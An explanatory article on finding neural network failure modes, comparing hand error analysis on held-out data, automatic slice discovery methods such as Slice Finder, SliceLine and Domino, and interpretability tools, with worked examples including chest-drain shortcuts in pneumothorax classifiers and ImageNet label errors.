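# Finding a neural network's failure modes: error analysis on held-out data compared with interpretability

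## Failure modes, held-out data and interpretability tools

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of new examples it gets right. A network with high accuracy can still have failure modes, which are describable kinds of input on which it does markedly worse than average. Typical examples are photographs taken at night and X-rays of an uncommon fracture. Researchers look for failure modes in two ways. In error analysis, they collect the network's mistakes on examples with known answers and look for what the mistakes have in common. With interpretability tools, they try to explain the network's decisions or describe what it computes internally.

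### Training, validation and test data

Developers of a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, start with a collection of examples and their correct answers, or labels, and divide it into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. They use the validation set to make choices that training leaves open, such as how large the network should be and when to stop training it. They use the test set only at the end, to measure how well the finished network performs. The validation and test sets together are called the held-out data. The European Union's AI Act includes the same division in its legal definitions. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, testing data are used for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance before it goes on the market.

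The separation matters because a network can memorise its training examples, so its score on them is a poor measure of how it will perform on new ones. Validation scores also end up too high, because a developer who trains fifty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score is selecting partly for luck. An untouched test set avoids both problems. However, Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that developers typically split a single collection at random. The test examples then share whatever peculiarities the training examples have.

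Average accuracy also hides poor performance on small groups of images. Suppose a network classifies 95% of a 10,000-image test set correctly, which leaves 500 mistakes. Suppose 200 of the images (2%) are of one kind, and the network gets 100 of these wrong. The other 9,800 images account for 400 mistakes, so accuracy on them is 95.9%. If the network had done equally well on the 200, its average would have been 95.9% instead of 95.0%. If it had got all 200 wrong, the average would still have been 94.0%. On a test set of only 1,000 images, a loss of 0.9 points would be hard to tell from chance, since the standard error of a 95% accuracy at that size is about 0.7 points.

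Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give this a formal definition. A slice S is a group of examples that share an attribute, and a model underperforms on it if

mean score inside S < mean score outside S − ε,

where ε is a margin that depends on the application. For accuracy they set ε at ten percentage points. The 2% above qualify easily, since 50 is far below 95.9 − 10.

An average can also rank models in the wrong order. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked five vision–language models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The questions covered seven findings, each present in exactly half of its images. MedGemma-4B had the best overall accuracy, 69.8% against 62.0% for Lingshu-7B, but it detected only 38% of the 432 collapsed lungs, while Lingshu detected 67%. On a second dataset,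 in which radiologists had outlined every collapsed lung, Lingshu raised more false alarms but still had the higher accuracy when images with and without a collapsed lung were weighted equally (80.6% against 71.1%). Two other models, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detected no collapsed lungs in either dataset. Their overall accuracies of 53.4% and 51.8% were barely above guessing, which showed that they performed poorly but not which diagnosis they missed altogether.

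### The chest-drain example

The best-known hidden failure mode in medical imaging also involves collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Untreated, it can kill within hours. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is plainly visible on X-rays taken afterwards.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the classifier's false alarms and misses and noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains so that the team could score the two groups separately. They measured the area under the ROC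 curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. When the classifier reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time on X-rays with a drain and 60% of the time on those without.

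The classifier did worst on patients without a drain, who still need treatment and so benefit most from a diagnosis. This was not apparent from the overall figure because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unrecognised subsets on which performance may differ.

Such a gap could arise even if the classifier did not rely on drains, because doctors might drain the larger collapses, which are easier to see with or without a tube. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence against that explanation. It reports the size of the collapse and the presence of tubes in 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital. Among patients with one collapsed lung, tubes were about equally common at every size (72% to 78% of cases),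 yet an algorithm trained on public data reached an AUC of 0.767 with a tube and 0.601 without. A later version, trained with expert-verified outlines of the lung's edge in every positive image, scored 0.892 and 0.831. This narrowed the gap from 0.17 to 0.06, but the later version also trained on images from more hospitals, so the outlines may not account for all of the improvement.

Newer models still have this problem. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight large pretrained image models on small collapses only. The best model detected 96.7% of cases when a tube was in the picture. On images without a tube, no model did better than guessing until the team retrained the whole network, and the best then detected 72%. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built training data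 in which 75% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. Their standard classifier scored an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together and 0.226 where they did not. An AUC of 0.226 means that in about 77% of pairs, the classifier gave a higher score to a patient with a drain and no collapse than to a patient with a collapse and no drain.

The size of the effect varies, however. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, measured AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without for a classifier built on MedCLIP, a medical image model. They also found that some of their drain labels were wrong, so the small gap is hard to interpret. The share of drains in ChestX-ray14 is also uncertain. It was 80% in Oakden-Rayner's test set and works out at 63% in that of Pedersen and colleagues. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*,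 counted drains in 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women with a collapsed lung in their sample, and they urge caution about the labels for this reason. The larger the share, the more the good performance on treated patients raises the average.

### Rare inputs, spurious correlations and wrong labels

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published cases and identified three common reasons why a model fails on a slice: the inputs are rare, the model learned a spurious correlation, or the labels are wrong.

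Neural networks tend to do worse on rare kinds of input because training reduces the total error over all examples, and a kind that makes up 1% of them adds little to that total. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this in a hip-fracture classifier with an almost perfect AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of cervical fractures (breaks through the neck of the thigh bone), which made up 13% of the fractures. Rare inputs are not always harder to classify, though. Among limb X-rays the same team examined, abnormal images with metal hardware in the body were uncommon but the easiest to classify, presumably because metal is so conspicuous.

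A spurious correlation is a link between some feature and the label that holds in the data but is not what the task is about. The link between drains and collapsed lungs is one example. Eyuboglu and colleagues list others, including skin-cancer classifiers that relied on the ink dermatologists use to mark suspicious spots. The resulting slice consists of all the examples in which the feature and label disagree. For drains, these are collapsed lungs without a tube, which the classifier tends to miss, and lungs with a tube but no collapse, which it tends to flag as collapsed. More data from the same hospitals would not fix this, since the new examples would repeat the correlation.

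Wrong labels do damage when they cluster in one kind of input. In the limb X-rays, only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease that a radiologist identified on review had been labelled "abnormal". The classifier's AUC was 0.76 on that disease and 0.91 overall, even though the disease was common. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the disease's visual signs are also subtle, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues treat as a further cause of failure. If the process that mislabelled the training data also produced the test labels, some of the network's apparent mistakes are correct answers.

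These causes often occur together. Collapsed lungs without a drain were a minority in the test data, lacked the conspicuous cue and, the team suspected, had poorer labels. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because they need different remedies. Collecting more examples helps with rarity, bad labels need correcting, and a spurious correlation needs examples where it doesn't hold.

### What error analysis and interpretability tools do

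Error analysis starts with held-out examples, the network's answers and the correct answers. The investigator reads the mistakes, or has an algorithm group them, proposes a property that many of them share, and compares the error rate on all examples with that property to the rate on the rest. The method is black-box, meaning it needs only the network's inputs and outputs, but it depends on someone noticing the property. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), the standard practice in medicine is to divide validation data by recorded patient attributes, which cannot reveal a subset that no one recorded. X-rays showing drains were such a subset until a radiologist looked at the images. A successful analysis yields a description of the inputs on which the network often fails and its error rate on them.

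An interpretability tool instead yields a statement about the network, such as that a certain region of an image drove a decision. Lipton distinguishes transparency, which is insight into how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which may give a user useful information about a decision without revealing the mechanism behind it. Many of these tools are white-box, meaning they need access to the network's parameters or to its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input.

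*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, describes saliency maps, also known as feature attributions, as marking the parts of an input that most influenced the output. A map that highlighted the tube and not the edge of the lung would point to the drain problem. But each map explains only one decision. In *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2024 MIT thesis, Casper notes that such tools can help diagnose a fault only if the investigator already has an example that triggers it.

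Feature synthesis does not require an example of the failure in the held-out data. An algorithm constructs an input, from scratch or from parts, and adjusts it until it strongly triggers a chosen output. A person then examines the input for clues about what the network responds to.

Other tools read the network's activations. The simplest is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from those activations alone. Kale and Bajwa trained probes on the two models that never reported a collapsed lung, and the probes could detect the condition from both models' activations, so the information was present inside the models but did not reach their answers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time, without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. Each feature then needs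 a label. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one language model wrote a label for each feature from passages of text that activated it, and another tested whether the label predicted the feature's activity on held-out passages. For the most important features of Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, the labels' average AUC ranged from 0.551, close to guessing, to 0.743, depending on the version of the autoencoder and on which model wrote the labels.

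Investigators often mix the two approaches. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe a common routine of examining saliency maps alongside the images by hand, and warn that it is slow and prone to confirmation bias. The cases above also show no clear division of labour between the approaches. A radiologist discovered the reliance on drains by reading errors, without examining the network's interior. Kale and Bajwa found the missing diagnosis by counting answers, and only then used probes to investigate where the information was lost. By contrast, Lipton cites earlier work on a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was correct in the records because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A test set from the same records would therefore have confirmed the rule, even though using it to decide who needs treatment first would have been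 dangerous.

Explanations take effort to produce and can be wrong, so their value depends on what an investigator could have learned without them. Some researchers hold that well-chosen held-out examples can reveal the same things, while others point to failures that no held-out example contains. This leaves the question of what an explanation adds when held-out examples already show where a model fails.

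## Preparing the held-out data and reading errors by hand

A developer can do error analysis by hand, like the radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains. As a running example, suppose a network sorts photographs from wildlife cameras into "deer", "fox" and "empty". The network misclassifies 1,200 (15%) of the 8,000 photographs in its validation set.

### Splitting the validation set

Once a developer has studied particular mistakes and changed the network to avoid them, the score on those examples tends to rise faster than the score on new ones. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022), a guide for engineers, therefore recommends randomly dividing a large validation set into a part to read and a part whose examples nobody reads. The developer measures accuracy on the unread part and can use it to choose between versions of the network. The test set remains separate from both parts.

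By Ng's rule of thumb, reading about 20 errors gives a rough sense of the main kinds, and reading about 100 gives a very good one. At a 15% error rate, finding 100 errors takes about 667 photographs (100 / 0.15), which leaves 7,333 unexamined. A more accurate network, with a 5% error rate, would require about 2,000. If the validation set is too small to divide, Ng would examine all of it by hand and accept a greater risk of overfitting.

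It helps to look for duplicates first. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) found that 797 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images were also in the training set, each under a different label. Removing the copies and retraining changed the accuracy of the paper's large model by only 0.1 points. The paper also reported near-duplicates from the same photo shoot, which are harder to detect. For the wildlife cameras, a burst of shots of one fox should go entirely into one part of the data, or the untouched part will contain near copies of images the developer has already examined.

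### The confusion matrix

The developer can sort the errors by label before reading any of them. A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true label and a column for each predicted label:

| True label | Predicted deer | Predicted fox | Predicted empty | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer (3,000) | 2,640 | 110 | 250 | 12% |
| Fox (1,000) | 190 | 560 | 250 | 44% |
| Empty (4,000) | 260 | 140 | 3,600 | 10% |

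Foxes are in 12.5% of the photographs but account for 37% of the errors. The rows show the network's misses and the columns show its false alarms. Of the 810 photographs it classified as "fox", 250 (31%) had no fox. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, group images by true label to study misses and by predicted label to study false alarms.

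The developer can compute the matrix on all 8,000 photographs without looking at the untouched ones, because it needs only labels and outputs. But the matrix cannot separate examples that share a label, so collapsed lungs with and without a drain would be in the same row.

### Reading, noting and counting

The next step is to read the errors in the part of the held-out data set aside for reading, or a random sample of them if there are too many. Random sampling matters if the counts will be used to estimate how common each kind of error is. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, a guide to evaluating language-model applications, Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend about 100 records chosen for diversity. Such a sample probably reveals more kinds of failure, but it gives a poor estimate of how common each one is.

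The reader writes a short note on each error, such as "night, only the tail visible", then merges similar notes into categories and counts them. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), Husain and Shankar advise people to annotate at least 30 records themselves before an AI agent suggests any failures, because its guesses can bias their judgement. They stop when further records neither reveal a new failure mode nor change an existing one. Ng keeps a spreadsheet with a row for each example and a column for each category, and rechecks earlier rows after adding a column. One photograph can be both dark and blurry, so the category percentages may add up to more than 100.

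Another option is to give each error a single label. In *EngTrace* (2025), a domain expert read 137 wrong answers that four language models gave to engineering problems, with up to 40 drawn at random per model. For each answer, the expert went through six questions in a fixed order, starting with the most fundamental kind of error, and stopped at the first "yes". The label therefore recorded the underlying error instead of its consequences. The expert could also choose "no error" if the answer was acceptable after all.

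### The most that fixing a category could gain

Suppose that 22 of the 100 wildlife errors are photographs taken at night. The estimated share is 22%, with a standard error of

√(0.22 × 0.78 / 100) ≈ 0.041.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from about 14% to 30%. The exact Clopper–Pearson method, which is safer for small counts, gives 14% to 31%.

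Multiplying the share by the overall error rate gives what Ng calls a ceiling, the most that work on the category could gain:

0.22 × 15% = 3.3 percentage points.

Accuracy could therefore rise from 85% to 88.3% at best. Allowing for the exact interval, the maximum gain is between 2.1 and 4.7 points. The real gain would usually be smaller, since few fixes correct every case and some cause new errors.

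In Ng's example, a team wants to spend a month stopping a cat detector with 90% accuracy from mistaking dogs for cats. This work can raise accuracy to at most 90.5% if dogs make up 5% of the detector's errors, or 95% if they make up half. The team can estimate dogs' share of the errors by looking through 100 misclassified images, which takes less than two hours.

The order of work depends on how serious each kind of error is as well as how often it occurs. If missing a fox is five times as bad as an ordinary error, 8 missed foxes in the sample matter more than 22 ordinary errors. Ng would also consider how much progress seems likely on each category and how much effort it would take.

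### Reading the successes too

That 22% of the errors happened at night does not make night a failure mode. The developer also needs to know how many of the correctly classified photographs were taken at night. Suppose the 667 photographs divide like this:

| | Wrong | Right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 22 | 125 | 15% |
| Day | 78 | 442 | 15% |

Night photographs make up 22% of the errors and 22% of the successes, so the network does equally well by day and by night. Someone who read only the errors might have spent a month needlessly trying to improve its performance at night. If only 23 of the 567 successes had been taken at night, then with the same errors the error rate would have been 49% at night (22 of 45) and 12.5% by day (78 of 622).

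Reading a random sample of the successes is enough. If the overall error rate is e, and the property occurs in a share w of the errors and a share r of the successes, then

error rate with the property = e·w / (e·w + (1 − e)·r).

Suppose night examples make up 15% of the held-out data and the model gets 22% of them wrong. If its error rate on the other examples is also 22%, night examples account for 15% of all errors. If its error rate on the others is only 4%, night examples account for 49%. Singla and colleagues rank groups by multiplying a group's error rate by its share of all errors, which gives the night group a score of 0.03 in the first case and 0.11 in the second. A significance test can then show whether chance alone might explain the difference in error rates between night and other examples.

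Experienced researchers have made this mistake. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) asked ten specialists to analyse BiDAF, a model that answers questions by picking out a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. Four of them independently suspected that it was confused by "distractors", such as a second person's name when the answer is a name. This description fitted 192 errors, 5.7% of the total. But the model was right 79% of the time when a distractor was present, compared with 80% across all questions whose answers were names, dates or similar items. Replacing the wrongly chosen phrase with a meaningless symbol corrected 48% of the 192 errors. Distractors therefore seem to have caused individual mistakes, even though the model was not markedly less accurate on passages containing them.

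Rondeau and Hazen (2018), in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, tested many such explanations against six systems' answers to the same 10,570 questions. Features that make a question hard for people were usually unrelated to whether the systems failed. For example, the school grade level of the text was barely better than guessing at predicting which questions all six systems got exactly right (AUC 0.53). The number of words from the question that appeared near the answer, a cruder feature, was a better predictor (0.60). Rondeau and Hazen warn that people tend to explain a machine's errors by the skills a human would need, even when a simpler explanation is available.

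### Wrong labels

Ng suggests giving mislabelled examples their own column in the spreadsheet. Whether to correct them depends on the network's error rate. If wrong labels account for 0.6 percentage points of a 10% error rate, they are 6% of the errors and do little harm. If the network improves to a 2% error rate, the same labels are 30% of the errors and can make it hard to tell which of two versions is better.

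Widely used image and language tests both contain errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all of ImageNet's validation images and found about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet class. A third of the images had more than one valid label. The image model DINOv3 beat SigLIP2 by 86.5% to 85.8% under the original labels but lost by 87.7% to 88.4% under the new ones. Part of this change comes from more lenient scoring, which accepts any valid label. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports errors in more than 9% of the questions reviewed from MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, and in 57% of those on virology.

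Correcting labels only where the network appears to be wrong biases the result, because the corrections can only raise accuracy. Examples on which the network and the label are wrong in the same way still count as correct. Ng considers this bias acceptable when building a product but not when publishing an accuracy figure. The relabelling of ImageNet suggests that the bias can be large. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, gained 5.1 points from the new labels, while EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, gained 0.05. EVA-02 had probably learned some recurring errors in the original labels, so about as many of its answers were newly marked wrong as newly marked right.

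Some test items have no agreed answer. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, had three lexicographers review a test in which models choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. On the hard items, the lexicographers' agreement was only 0.537, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone reading errors on such items needs a third verdict besides "mistake" and "not a mistake", like the "undecidable" available to the raters in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020).

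### A hand analysis of ImageNet errors

In 2022 Vasudevan and colleagues examined all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, an image classifier with three billion parameters, made on about 20,000 ImageNet images for which experts had already listed the acceptable labels. In 221 cases no one had assessed the model's answer before, so all five members of a panel judged each one and discussed any disagreement. They found that the model was right or the label was wrong in 140 of these cases. After re-examining the rest of the 676, they had found 298 (44%) in total that were correct, unclear or badly labelled. This left 378 mistakes and raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%.

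The panel sorted the 378 into four categories:

| Category | Example | Share | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar classes confused | Wall clock classified as a sundial | 64.0% | 242 |
| Object resembles a class but belongs to none | Chinchilla classified as a hamster | 14.3% | 54 |
| Spurious correlation | "Desktop computer" for a desk with a screen and mouse but no computer | 13.8% | 52 |
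| Unusual example of its class | Stove classified as a hamper | 7.9% | 30 |

Reviewers rated about 41% of the mistakes as major, meaning obvious to someone who knows the class definitions. A second model, Greedy Soups, had 249 mistakes that were confirmed in a similar review, in proportions that did not differ significantly from the first model's.

The largest category was little help in deciding what to fix. Most pairs of confused classes occurred only once or twice, and the two most frequent pairs, one of lizards and one of lemurs, occurred five times each. Eliminating either confusion would remove at most 5 of the 378 mistakes, or about 0.03 percentage points of error. The panel also reviewed only mistakes, so its counts cannot show whether the model does worse on similar classes than on others or whether ImageNet just contains many similar classes.

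### Drifting categories, rare kinds and overfitting

Categories tend to shift as the reader sees more examples. Volkov and colleagues expected to fix their guidelines in advance, but had to revise them repeatedly, for instance to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun. They then began a second pass over images they had already labelled. It helps to reread the first examples once the definitions are final. People can also interpret the same category differently. When Wu and colleagues asked their ten specialists to reproduce a published category, "imprecise answer boundaries", their groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors, although the specialists were confident that they had followed the original. Wu and colleagues recommend definitions that leave no room for interpretation, such as "longer than 20 tokens" (words or punctuation marks) instead of "long".

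A sample of 100 errors can easily miss a rare kind. A kind that makes up 1% of the errors, or 12 of the 1,200 in the wildlife example, has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of not appearing in the sample. If a kind doesn't appear, the developer can rule out only that it makes up more than about 3% of all the errors. If a rare kind would be dangerous, the developer can look for extra examples using the confusion matrix or recorded details such as the time of day, and leave those examples out when estimating each kind's share of the errors.

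Overfitting shows up as a gap in accuracy between the two parts of the validation set. Suppose several rounds of fixes have raised accuracy from 85% to 91% on the photographs the developer examined, but only to 87% on the others. The 87% is the better estimate, and Ng would replace the examined part with fresh examples. With 667 photographs, the standard error is more than one percentage point, so a small gap could be due to chance.

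The main practical limit is labour. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) criticises the panel's method as slow, dependent on experts who are rarely available, and inconsistent where they err or disagree. Patterns can be hard to see even in a short list. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues display all 155 errors of a network that detects cars and invite readers to find the trends. Several are labelling mistakes, in which a car is labelled as something else. Their software, which groups errors automatically, picked out photographs taken from inside a car.

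## Grouping errors automatically

In slice discovery, an algorithm sorts the errors. It searches the held-out data for slices, which are groups of examples that have high error and share a recognisable property. A person then interprets the slices it finds.

### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu and colleagues define the task by its inputs and outputs. The inputs are a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples. The output is a list of slicing functions, each of which takes an example and its label and returns 1 if the example belongs to the slice and 0 if it doesn't. If the classifier underperforms on a true slice S, the search succeeds when at least one slicing function ψ satisfies

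P(S = 1 | ψ = 1) > β,

where β is a threshold. With β = 0.8, more than 80% of the examples that ψ picks out must belong to S. The function does not have to pick out all of S, since twenty X-rays without a drain can reveal the failure mode even if the data contain two hundred.

Researchers also differ on what to compare a slice with. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare it with the examples outside it. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, compare it with the whole dataset and require

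mean error inside S > mean error overall + ε.

A slice's error rate can be compared with the overall average or with the error rate on the rest of the data. If the slice makes up a share p of the data, the first gap is (1 − p) times the second. The two gaps are nearly equal for a slice of 2%. But if a slice contains half the data and its error rate is 20 points above that of the other half, it is only 10 points above the average.

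An algorithm could easily produce a slice with a 100% error rate by grouping every mistake together. A slice therefore also needs to be coherent, meaning that its members share a property a person can name. Methods differ mostly in how they try to achieve coherence.

### Data with recorded attributes

In a table of customers or patients, each row lists properties such as age and occupation, and an algorithm can combine these to build slices. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes a system called Slice Finder that does this. Each slice is defined by a combination of conditions, such as "country = Germany and sex = male", which also serves as its description.

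Their example is a classifier that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They measure its error by log loss, which is 0 for a perfect classifier and 0.693 for one that always gives each answer a probability of 50%.

| Slice | People | Log loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
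| Professional occupations | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The effect size compares the losses inside the slice with those outside it:

effect size = √2 × (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside).

An effect size of 1 means that the two groups differ by about one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Professionals have a higher loss than men but a smaller effect size. Their average loss is 0.12 higher than that of everyone else, which is about 0.33, while men's average loss is 0.19 higher than women's.

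Slice Finder reports a slice if its effect size exceeds a threshold, the effect is statistically significant, and no smaller subset of its conditions qualifies. It lists slices with fewer conditions first and breaks ties by putting larger slices first. Because the system tests many slices, it has to correct for multiple tests. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%. Slice Finder keeps a budget for false alarms, which limits how lenient each test can be.

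The number of combinations grows quickly. With ten attributes of five values each, a slice can fix each attribute at one of its values or leave it open, which gives 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations. Slice Finder searches from short combinations to longer ones and stops when it has enough slices. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this can miss the worst ones. If "night" qualifies, for example, Slice Finder never reports "night and rain", even if the error there is far higher. Their own algorithm gives every slice a score:

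score = α × (slice error / average error − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / slice size − 1).

Here n is the number of examples, and α sets the importance of error relative to size. With α = 0.95, a slice that contains 10% of the data and has three times the average error scores 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 9 = 1.45. A slice with 1% of the data and five times the average error scores −1.15, so SliceLine leaves it out, since it reports only slices with positive scores. A score can be positive only if α is above 0.5, because a slice's total error cannot exceed that of the whole dataset. The paper's listing of the algorithm gives α = 0.5 as the default.

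SliceLine finds the highest-scoring slices without checking every combination of conditions. Adding a condition can only remove examples from a slice, so neither its size nor its total error can grow. If only 60 of the 8,000 wildlife photographs show rain and the minimum slice size is 80, the algorithm can discard every combination that includes rain. It uses the same reasoning to calculate the highest score a combination could reach, and drops the combination if that score is below those of the best slices found so far.

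Automatic grouping needs a correction like Slice Finder's, or a check on fresh data, to guard against false discoveries. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely because their slices have a minimum size and people inspect the results, but a minimum of 80 photographs gives little protection. At an average error rate of 15%, the standard error for 80 photographs is 4 points, so among a thousand slices of that size, a few would reach 27% by chance.

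### How Domino works

Photographs rarely come with a list of what they show, so Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) starts by representing each image as an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. It then groups the images and names the groups.

For ordinary photographs, Domino takes the embedding from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and their captions to place an image near the text that describes it. CLIP probably represents specialised images such as X-rays poorly, so the team trained similar networks on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports. If the embedding is long, Domino compresses it to 128 numbers.

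The grouping step uses a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups and estimates the properties of each. In Domino, a group j has a share of the data, P(Sⱼ), and a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings around a central point. It also has its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predicted labels. For example i, write zᵢ for the embedding, yᵢ for the true label and ŷᵢ for the classifier's prediction. Domino looks for the groups that maximise

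Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ.

It does so by alternating between calculating the probability that each example belongs to each group and re-estimating the groups with these probabilities as weights.

Raising the exponent γ makes the groups reflect errors more strongly but can make them less coherent. Suppose a photograph of a fox, which the network classified as "empty", could belong to either of two groups that consist mostly of foxes. In group A, 80% of the predictions are "empty", and in group B only 5% are. With γ = 1, the prediction favours group A by 16 to 1. With γ = 10, the value the team used in its experiments, it favours group A by 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, to 1. The weight has to be large because the embedding contributes up to 128 numbers, which would otherwise outweigh the label and prediction. At γ = 0, errors have no effect and the model groups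 images by similarity alone. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ if the slices look incoherent, and raising it if the classifier does not do badly on them.

Because the model treats labels and predictions separately, it tends to put misses and false alarms in different groups. Domino fits 25 groups and returns those in which the mix of labels differs most from the mix of predictions. But if a group contained equal numbers of foxes classified as deer and deer classified as foxes, the two mixes would be identical and Domino would discard the group, even though every prediction in it was wrong. Such groups are less likely because Domino starts each group with examples from a single cell of the confusion matrix.

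To name a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of the slice's members and subtracts the average embedding of their most common class. Without the subtraction, the best name for a slice of cars would probably be "car". Domino then compares the difference with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest phrase. For ImageNet, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia.

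On the car detector from the previous section, the highest-ranked phrases for one slice described car interiors, and its 15 images did show car interiors. Eyuboglu and colleagues also show slices of off-road driving, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles, as well as one whose images seem to have nothing in common. The naming step returns a closest phrase even for a slice like this last one, so a plausible name is not evidence that the slice is coherent.

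### The 2022 test of Domino

Measuring how often a method misses a slice requires models with known weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues created them by altering the training data. In one case they selected celebrity photographs so that eyeglasses and neckties usually appeared together, then trained a network to detect neckties. The network correctly classified 99.1% of all people without a tie, but only 51.9% of the people without a tie who wore glasses. When they ran Domino without giving it any information about the glasses, the ten highest-ranked images in one of its slices all showed people with glasses and no tie.

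They repeated this in 1,235 settings, of which 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. In some settings the slice was rare, making up 1% to 10% of its class. In others they created a spurious correlation or gave part of the slice wrong labels. Their main measure was precision-at-10, the share of the ten highest-ranked examples in a discovered slice that belong to the known slice.

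Domino found 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first, out of thousands of phrases, in about 35% of the settings with rare slices and about 40% of the others. Because it missed most of the slices, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a network has no failure modes. Some of the misses may not reflect a flaw in Domino, since a trained network can have weaknesses besides the known one. The team therefore also simulated classifiers whose remaining errors were random, and Domino often scored higher on these.

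One experiment bears directly on whether it helps to look inside the network. The team kept Domino's grouping step and replaced the CLIP embedding with activations from the classifier's own final layer, which several earlier methods had used. On photographs, precision-at-10 fell by nearly 15 points. An embedding from BiT, a network that had learned from images alone, did as well as CLIP, so the advantage came from using an outside network and not from the captions. (The captions are still necessary for naming slices.)

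The gap was much smaller on slices caused by a spurious correlation. A network that relies on glasses to detect neckties must represent glasses somewhere in its activations, but it may not represent a rare kind of image that it never learned to distinguish. The classifier's activations were also competitive on correlation slices in chest X-rays, and again did worst on rare and mislabelled slices.

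A second experiment kept the embedding fixed and varied the grouping method. On photographs with rare or mislabelled slices, Domino's mixture model scored 0.639, about twice the score of the next-best method. But on correlation slices, it scored lower than a baseline that did no grouping and just returned the cells of the confusion matrix.

Suppose, for example, that 50 of 1,000 people without a tie wear glasses, and the network wrongly detects a tie on 24 of those 50 and on 5 of the other 950. Then 24 of the 29 false alarms (83%) show people with glasses. Anyone who looks through the false alarms will see the pattern, and an algorithm that divides them further can only make it less obvious. A developer who suspects a spurious correlation should therefore look through the examples in each cell of the confusion matrix before trying anything more elaborate.

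### Other ways to group images

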